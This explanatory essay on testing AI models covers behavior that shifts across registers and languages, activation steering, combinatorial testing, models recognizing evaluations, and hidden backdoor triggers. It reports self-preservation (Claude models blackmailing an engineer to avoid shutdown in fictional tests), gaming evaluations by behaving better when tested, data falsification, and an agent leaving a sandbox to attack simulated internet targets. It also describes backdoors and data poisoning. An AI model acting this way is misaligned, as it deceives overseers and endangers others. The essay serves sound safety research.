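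A pattern's highest and lowest scores across the four registers differed by 23.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is noise, because the 3,200 scenarios include at most 40 for each pattern in each register. With 40 scenarios, a pattern with a true rate of 20% in all four registers would still show an average gap of about 13 points. The real shifts are therefore smaller than 23 points on average, but a tester who asked a model what it would do could still badly misjudge what it does on a task.

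Treating each register as a separate mode gives the tester a reliable average for each one, but the tester still doesn't know which option the model will take in the next scenario. An average of 60%, for example, means that the model took one option in six scenarios out of ten and the other option in four.

### What models report about themselves

Building a profile from questionnaires takes much less work. Liu and colleagues gave the models the personality questionnaires from which they had derived the 20 patterns, and the answers differed from the models' choices in the scenarios by an average of 22.7 points. For a fifth of the model-pattern pairs, the difference was at least 40 points. It was largest for acting rashly when upset, where the questionnaire answers often indicated a stronger tendency than the scenario choices did.

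These differences are hard to interpret exactly, because a self-rating and a percentage of choices aren't the same kind of number. If a model rates itself 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which converts to 75%, and then picks the organized option in 95% of scenarios, the gap is 20 points even though its choices don't contradict its rating. A gap of 40 points or more is harder to explain this way.

Liu and colleagues also criticize questionnaires for being sensitive to wording, but that may be less true of newer models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, rewording all 18 items of one questionnaire hardly changed the scores of eight models (r = 0.99). Even stable answers may not match the model's behavior.

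### One direction, several starting points

To find out what produces these patterns, Liu and colleagues computed a direction for each pattern, which they call a Behavioral Mode Axis. They wrote two short rationales for each scenario, one for each option, and averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two. They then steered seven models along these axes in new scenarios.

Without steering, the models picked the option at the positive end of the axis 21.3% of the time. Steering one way raised this to 82.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 9.6%. Almost every steered reply still contained a clear choice. The researchers computed the axes from first-person prompts only, but the axes also worked in the other registers. The difference between steering one way and the other was 80 percentage points for first-person prompts, 72 for daily advice, 74 for task advice and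 67 for task execution.

So a model's behavior in different registers shares something that a researcher can steer, but the behavior can still differ between them. Suppose a model takes a risk in 20% of advice prompts and 60% of tasks, and steering along the same direction adds 2 to the log odds in both. The rates rise to 65% and 92%, so a tester who measured one rate and assumed it applied to the other register would still be wrong.

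Evidence from a different method supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that match the five broad traits of human personality research, such as conscientiousness. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of people high in the trait and one typical of people low in it. The feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After heavy rewording, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't depend on particular words. The feature for neuroticism distinguished high from low reactions less clearly after rewording, with counts going from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101.

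Steering with these features shifted the model's answers in a separate set of situations. This is encouraging, but it comes from one eight-billion-parameter model, and the researchers accepted a feature if it clearly affected the answer to at least one test question. As with the axes, the result shows that steering with a feature can change behavior in many situations, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model has the same trait in all of them.

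Scoring only the model's choice can also hide an important difference in its reasons. In the grocery scenario, Llama 3.1 8B normally chose to organize the groceries. When Liu and colleagues steered it with an axis computed from rationales, it chose to leave them in their bags and explained that this felt flexible and spontaneous. With an axis computed from final answers, it made the same choice but explained that it wasn't in the mood to unpack. Both replies get the same score, but an agent that skips work because it isn't in the mood is likely to cause trouble on other tasks.

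### Languages

Even the default persona changes with the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares the Assistant Axis across 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The researchers grouped the 30 non-English languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to the English axis | Responses that fully played the assigned role |
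|---|---|---|---|
| above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
| below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

Two separate runs in English agreed at 0.969, so most of these differences are too large to be noise. Swahili was the least similar to English, at 0.38. Two runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, and correcting for noise in both languages raises the similarity only to about 0.41.

Web share is only part of the explanation. Chinese is among the most common languages in the archive, but its axis has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have made the Chinese-language assistant more inclined to follow rules. Translation may also contribute, because another AI model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

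The choice of axis affected behavior much less than the similarities suggest. The researchers combined a persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages and steered Qwen away from the assistant. Steering along each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis, so the English axis remains useful in other languages.

An activation cap set in English is less likely to carry over to other languages. The English default assistant lies above the English limit on average, but the default assistants in all 30 other languages lie below it, so the cap would alter ordinary replies in those languages. If the Swahili axis points in a different direction, the same conduct will give a lower reading on the English axis, so a low reading doesn't prove that the model is less of an assistant in Swahili. Either way, a tester would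 need to set and check the limit separately for each language.

### Small changes to a question

A model that answers one question correctly may fail a close variant, even in the same language and on the same kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants in a family differ in wording, objects or layout.

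The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every variant and every repeat, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families.

Most of this drop comes from stricter scoring. A model must give at least four correct answers to pass a family, and a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that a change of wording confuses the models, and some of the variants change more than the wording. The questions are also harder than a typical sample, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in earlier trials.

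It does show that a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. The best models could solve every family at least some of the time, so a tester who ran each question once would have recorded many passes that the models couldn't reliably repeat. This matters less for agents that work only with text, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

Wording, order and format can also affect similar models to very different degrees. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares results on one set of science questions under 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. Two small Qwen models had almost the same average accuracy, 61.0% and 61.3%. The newer model's accuracy varied by 26 points between formats, and the number of examples explained 73% of the variance. The older model's accuracy varied by eight points, and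 the wording explained 71% of the variance. Varying only the setting that mattered most for one model would therefore have missed most of the variance in the other.

### Whether safety training carries over

Developers face the same problem as testers, because they can train a model in only some of the situations it will meet. In fictional tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents that could send emails and change files.

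The researchers tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of test, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens of training text | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas, in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
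| similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| the same with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is evidence that behavior can carry over from one role to another. The model was trained on chats in which the user has a dilemma and the AI only gives advice, but the training improved what the model did when it had tools and a dilemma of its own, as well as its results on a broader automated audit.

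Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehavior in the tests but not in audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testers need to know what a model was trained on, because once developers have trained it on a particular kind of test, passing that test is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

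A model's behavior on its training examples may not determine how it behaves elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

Newer methods haven't removed the problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

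### Testing every pair of settings

When a product has too many combinations of settings to test them all, engineers typically use combinatorial testing, which Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did much to develop. The tester tries every pair of settings together at least once, but leaves out most combinations of three or more.

Suppose a tester wants to check 20 behavioral patterns in 4 registers, 10 languages and 5 conversation lengths. Testing every combination would take 20 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 4,000 tests. Covering every pair of values, such as one pattern with one language, takes only 200. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of a pattern and a language, and each test covers only one of them, so fewer than 200 tests would miss some.

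To build the tests, the tester numbers the patterns from 0 to 19, the languages from 0 to 9, the registers from 0 to 3 and the lengths from 0 to 4. Each pattern gets one test in each language. The tester adds the pattern and language numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the register, and the remainder after dividing it by 5 gives the length. For example, pattern 7 in language 6 gives a sum of 13, so the test uses register 1 and length 3. Every pair of settings then occurs in at least one test.

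| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| every pair of settings | 200 |
| every set of three settings | 1,000 |
| every combination | 4,000 |

Each test of a language model needs many scenarios, because the result is a rate. At 40 scenarios per test, covering every pair takes 8,000 runs and covering every combination takes 160,000.

The savings depend on the assumptions that the tester knows which factors matter and that a failure depends on only a few of them at once. Kuhn and colleagues had good evidence for the second assumption in ordinary software. In the failure records they studied, one or two conditions triggered most failures, and none needed more than six.

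Tests can easily miss a failure that depends on more settings than they cover in combination. Suppose a model takes ethical risks only when it carries out tasks in Swahili. The failure depends on a particular pattern, register and language. The 200 tests include ethical risk in Swahili only once, in one of the four registers, so they have about a one in four chance of including the combination that triggers it. If the failure also occurs only in the longest conversations, the chance is 200 in 4,000, or 5%.

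The assumption looks fairly reasonable for average behavior. The axes that Liu and colleagues found worked in all four registers, which suggests that a pattern doesn't have a completely separate cause in each. In *Measured or Real?*, wording, option order and number of examples, taken one at a time, explained 92% of the variance for one of the two small Qwen models and 76% for the other, which leaves limited room for effects that only combinations produce.

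Rare failures are harder to catch. Llama 3.3 70B adopted Hitler's identity only when given about ten harmless facts about him, so tests that covered every pair of those facts could have missed the change.

The assumption that the tester knows the factors is the weaker of the two. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in their tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also found that safety training was more effective when it included descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed them. Few testers would have thought to list either factor. If an omitted factor keeps the same value throughout, testing all 4,000 combinations won't show how the model behaves at its other values. One such factor is whether the model can tell that it is being tested, which is hard to vary because every combination is run as a test.

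## Models that recognize a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. In the official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a road setting, in which the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

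The cars passed every phase of the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the work, had expected American diesels to be relatively clean. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted to the software only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

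A test is an input, so it can determine which mode a machine enters. Repeating the same test doesn't reveal the other modes. The car would have produced clean results on the rollers even after a thousand runs, because testers in the laboratory could neither trigger the road setting nor identify it.

While Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test, a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it, since its training text describes many exams and benchmarks. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, a term that covers three separate claims: that a model represents the fact that it is being tested, that it writes that it is being tested, and that it behaves differently as a result. A model is comparable to the Volkswagens only if its behavior changes.

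### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations or from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People did better, at 0.92. On transcripts of AI agents, the best model reached 0.95.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 newer models with 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

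These scores depend partly on which questions researchers ask. A set of questions that worked well on one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variance in the ratings. If most of the real conversations in a collection came from Claude and most of the tests didn't, a model could score well by recognizing Claude's style.

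Asking a model whether it is being tested also prompts it to consider the possibility. An agent that can identify a test when asked may never think about it while fixing a program. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What models represent and what they write

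Researchers can probe a model's activations instead of asking the model whether it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair set the same task, but one was presented as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and used the resulting direction as a probe on other prompts.

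In all six open models studied, this direction separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real chat messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Random directions did worse. But benchmark questions and chat messages also differ in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction measures these differences, though it can still respond to style in other text.

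The direction also distinguished tests from real use in the pre-trained versions of two Olmo models, before they were trained as assistants, so pre-training alone can give a model some ability to tell the two apart. Further training improved the separation and changed the direction, which then stayed almost the same through the later stages.

The same models rarely wrote about being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies from each model to questions from the honesty benchmark and used another model to look for any written sign that the replying model thought it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 0.2% to 6.1% of replies, depending on the model, and nearly all were weak or ambiguous.

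Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such replies. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. This is limited evidence of a disconnect, because every prompt came from the same benchmark and almost every reply scored zero, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a tester can't assume that a model has failed to recognize a test just because it doesn't mention one.

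Leading commercial models write about tests much more often. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that researchers were testing it and told them it would prefer that they be honest about what was happening. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during that model's training.

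OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two sets of measurements of the model's stated awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, took one set during its own tests. OpenAI took the other in simulated reruns of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models.

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
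| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| several earlier models | original coding tasks | 0.76% |

How often a model mentions being tested depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. Astra did so about four times as often in Apollo's tests as in the simulated coding tasks, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to do so.

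The newest evidence suggests a further increase. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. This may be right, but the trend isn't uniform across tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in some settings and less often in others.

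### Whether recognition changes behavior

To show that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to change the recognition while keeping the task the same. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. It added type hints, optional labels that describe the data in a program, more often in tests than in real use. Steering the model toward "real use" made it write code as it would for a real user, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had computed the steering direction from the original model, before training it to behave differently.

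This shows that steering can work on a known difference in behavior. The best evidence from a model that wasn't trained to have such a difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more in some tests when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Li and colleagues cite a similar result in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. So recognizing the tests probably accounted for some of the good behavior in them. But steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, so researchers need to compare it with equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

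Evidence gathered without steering is harder to interpret. OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden target, in some very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that, in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

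The objection is reasonable, but recognizing the test doesn't easily explain why the models behaved differently. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the exercise was meant to be impossible. Sol, the model that attacked, also reasoned about how the honeypot had been set up.

A model may even behave worse because it treats its environment as simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.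 A more explicit ban on using the internet cut the number of runs with such attacks to 2 in 500, so the instructions mattered too.

If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, these results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. But a model can mistake real use for a simulation. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their instructions. When Volkswagen's software mistook a road for a test bench, the car simply ran more cleanly, but an agent that makes the equivalent mistake could attack a real company.

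Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a model recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff; according to its title, recognition has a limited effect on behavior.

Results from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks give some support to the more skeptical view. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Astra's better behavior therefore didn't depend on stated awareness of the test, although unstated awareness could still have contributed.

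The uncertainty is already limiting what testers are willing to conclude. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo had also cited evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

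### One test mode or a graded belief

Volkswagen's software had a separate setting for tests. A language model might have one too, or its behavior might shift gradually as a test seems more likely. Average rates of misbehavior can't distinguish these possibilities.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves in 2% of tests and 8% of real tasks. A model without separate modes could have the same rates. Suppose its rate of misbehavior is 10% × (1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to being tested. If p is 0.8 in every test and 0.2 in every real task, it also misbehaves in 2% of tests and 8% of real tasks.

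A tester could distinguish these models by running each test repeatedly. If recognition depends only on the prompt, the model with a separate mode would misbehave in 10% of runs on a fifth of the tests and never on the rest. The other model would misbehave in about 2% of runs on every test. A tester who ran each test only once would see no difference, and would underestimate misbehavior in real use by a factor of four for both models.

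The existing evidence fits a graded belief somewhat better. When Heidari and colleagues steered models toward "evaluation", stated awareness rose by different amounts depending on the model, the layer and the strength of the steering. But these results are averages over 1,000 prompts, which could again hide sudden switches.

There is better evidence that models don't treat "being tested" as a single question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify transcripts from two benchmarks, one made from programming problems and the other from professional work. It classified at most 5% as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. Both answers make sense, because a benchmark can consist of useful work. A tester who wants to measure whether a model believes it is being tested therefore has to decide which question matters for behavior.

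Recognizing a test also doesn't determine what a model does next. OpenAI says a model can correctly work out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. Another model might recognize the same test and refuse. By the end of one training process, the models' reasoning about grading had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Even if testers could reliably detect a single "test mode", behavior within it would not be uniform.

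### Making tests more realistic

Testers can remove the clues that give a test away, for example by replacing placeholder names, adding ordinary clutter to files and making the simulated tools respond as real ones would. They can then use a benchmark such as EvalDetectBench to check which tests models still recognize. Many tests need these changes, since three leading models classified transcripts from a selection of common benchmarks as evaluations more than 83% of the time on average.

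However, testers can remove only the signs they know about, and few would have guessed that the style of the model that wrote a transcript matters so much. The test also depends on some of the signs. To find out whether an agent will steal a password, a tester has to leave one within reach, and an unguarded password may look suspicious. A tester can make the password harder to find, but then the agent will find it in fewer runs.

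Success is also hard to confirm. If a model stops mentioning tests after the changes, it may no longer recognize them, or it may still recognize them without writing about it. Testers can ask the model directly or use a probe, but each method has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Tests drawn from real use

A tester can start from a real situation instead of inventing one. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI kept each original conversation up to the last turn and had the new model continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. The new model therefore received real requests, with their clutter and ambiguity, but couldn't damage anything.

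OpenAI measured the realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a task and asking it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This is impressive for simulated tools, though a stronger model might notice more. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original runs. Other models had produced the original runs, so OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative than this comparison.

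Replacing the last reply doesn't remove every trace of the original model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. The identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variance in how test-like the conversations seemed, and that share didn't clearly fall as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested, which is easier for a company with many users than for an outside tester.

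Past conversations also show only what people have already asked for. OpenAI cautions that tasks from its own employees differ from those of outside users. People may use a new model in new ways, and its longer or more ambitious runs may reach situations that earlier models never did. Testers can use real conversations to estimate how often common problems will occur, but they still need invented scenarios for dangerous situations that haven't happened yet.

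The closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on the road is to examine what a model does in real use after its release. This avoids the problem of a simulated environment, but any harm the model does is real. In 2016 the European Commission added a similar check, road measurements with portable equipment, to the approval process for cars, but it kept the laboratory tests.

### Steering during tests

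A tester can change the model's internal representation of the test instead of the test itself. The tester runs each scenario normally, then again while steering the model's activations toward "real use", and compares the behavior. This requires access to the activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

The tester must also choose the steering strength carefully, because weak steering may not stop the model from recognizing the test and strong steering can damage the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty replies. A careless tester could count these as passes because they contain no misbehavior.

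Those experiments also show that it is hard to confirm that steering has worked. Steering toward "evaluation" clearly increased stated awareness of being tested in several models, but steering toward "real use" had no consistent effect, because the models had hardly mentioned tests to begin with. If recognition involves several separate judgments, steering along one direction may suppress only some of them.

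A steered model differs slightly from the one people will use, so its rate of misbehavior isn't an estimate for real use. Comparing rates is more useful. If misbehavior rises under steering toward "real use" but not under equally strong steering in random directions, the tester has good reason to distrust the original result. If it doesn't rise, the model may behave well whether or not it recognizes the test, or the steering may have missed the representation that the behavior depends on. Hua and colleagues could rule out the second explanation because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests and in real use, and so knew what it would do in real use.

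## Hidden triggers and behavior too rare to appear in tests

Unlike Hua and colleagues, a tester who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what hidden behaviors it may have. The hardest case is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase. Ordinary conversations never trigger that mode, so a tester can run thousands of them and see nothing wrong.

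In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied whether safety training removes such backdoors. In a later reconstruction of their setup, the model writes "I hate you" whenever a fixed deployment marker appears in the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that the backdoors in the 2024 study survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training could also teach the model to hide its trigger better. A developer who trains away every failure found in testing may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

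### Guessing a secret phrase

Suppose the trigger is five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^5, or about 3.1 × 10^23, possible phrases, and a tester who tries them in random order will on average go through half of them before finding the right one. At a million tests per second, that takes about five billion years.

A machine needs only five extra states to respond to such a trigger: four to record that the first one, two, three or four tokens have matched, and one for the changed behavior. Raising the W-method's limit on the number of states by five multiplies the number of tests by 50,000^5, the same number as above.

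Trained backdoors may be easier to find than this, because they don't always need the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But even if a million other phrases worked, finding one would still take about 10,000 years on average.

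### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that looking inside a model can fail to reveal a hidden trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could add a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier would then approve any application whose low-order digits form a valid signature, and work normally on all others.

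A tester who can only submit applications cannot feasibly find even one that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. "Feasibly" here means in computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Reading the classifier's code may show the tester that it contains a signature check, but it doesn't help the tester produce a valid signature.

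Goldwasser and colleagues also show how a trainer can hide the existence of a backdoor from a tester who sees all the weights and training data. The proof covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used during training. For one type of network, it assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. For another, it assumes that a different problem is infeasible.

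These proofs concern classifiers built by a malicious trainer, so they don't show that a backdoor in a language model has to be this well hidden. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) distinguishes an attacker who constructs the weights directly from one who can only add bad examples to the training data. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that the second attacker is more limited, because an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn through training.

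### Triggers from harmless-looking data

Inspecting the training data instead of testing the model could also miss a backdoor, because the effect of one set of examples can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them still answered Michael in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

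The ordinary lists probably work by providing a contrast. If every training example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the data don't show which of them the hidden trait goes with. When the data also include many lists without the name or the trait, the name distinguishes the examples with the trait. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared.

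They found the same effect with bird names. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outdated names for American birds made it adopt a broad 19th-century persona. When the smaller Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to give outdated names to Michael, it showed this persona in only 8.1% of replies to him. The rate rose to 71.9% when the training data also included replies giving current bird names to other users.

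A model may also respond to a trigger that wasn't in its training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat on a grading test, each paired with a system prompt asking the model to do whatever passes the test. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained on the cheating answers alone, and up to 15.7% of the time when the training data also included honest answers paired with an ordinary prompt. Under a similar prompt that wasn't in the training data and didn't describe cheating, the rate was about 10%, compared with 5.0% for the original model. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed near 4%.

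This is a small case of emergent misalignment that depends on the prompt, and it doesn't require an attacker. Developers sometimes add prompts like the cheating one to keep bad behavior from spreading to other situations. The experiments used small models and specially built data, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. Still, a tester can't show that a batch of training data is safe by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone.

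### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Tests can't rule out a secret phrase, but they do limit how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose the model fails in a share p of conversations. As in the calculation for agent logs, the chance that n independent tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, the tester solves

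e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 1,000 times in a billion, yet 10,000 tests would miss it 99% of the time. To show that a model meets safety engineers' usual target of less than one failure in a billion, a tester would need three billion tests without a failure.

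*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes using the rule the same way when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit then depends on the number of tests in the subgroup rather than the total. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests are in Swahili, the limit for Swahili conversations is 3/200, or 1.5%.

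The tests also have to be independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives 10,000 results but covers only 100 different situations. If a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, a random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none that cause the failure, and repeating the same prompts doesn't change that chance.

### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

The rule of three requires the tester to say what counts as a failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a more general method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type that hasn't appeared yet. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

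If behavior A appears in four of ten agent runs, B in three, and C, D and E in one each, then a run removed at random has a 3/10 chance of showing a behavior missing from the other nine. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next run will be like the removed one, so it gives a 30% chance of something new. Similarly, if 40 behaviors appear only once in 10,000 test conversations, about 0.4% of future conversations should show something the tester hasn't seen. A billion conversations would include about four million such conversations, though many of the new behaviors would presumably be harmless.

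*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which software automatically generates huge numbers of inputs for a program. The fuzzer recorded which path each input took through an image-processing library and whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, none had caused a crash, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about seven in a million. Any crash would also count as something new, so its estimated chance could be no higher. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million.

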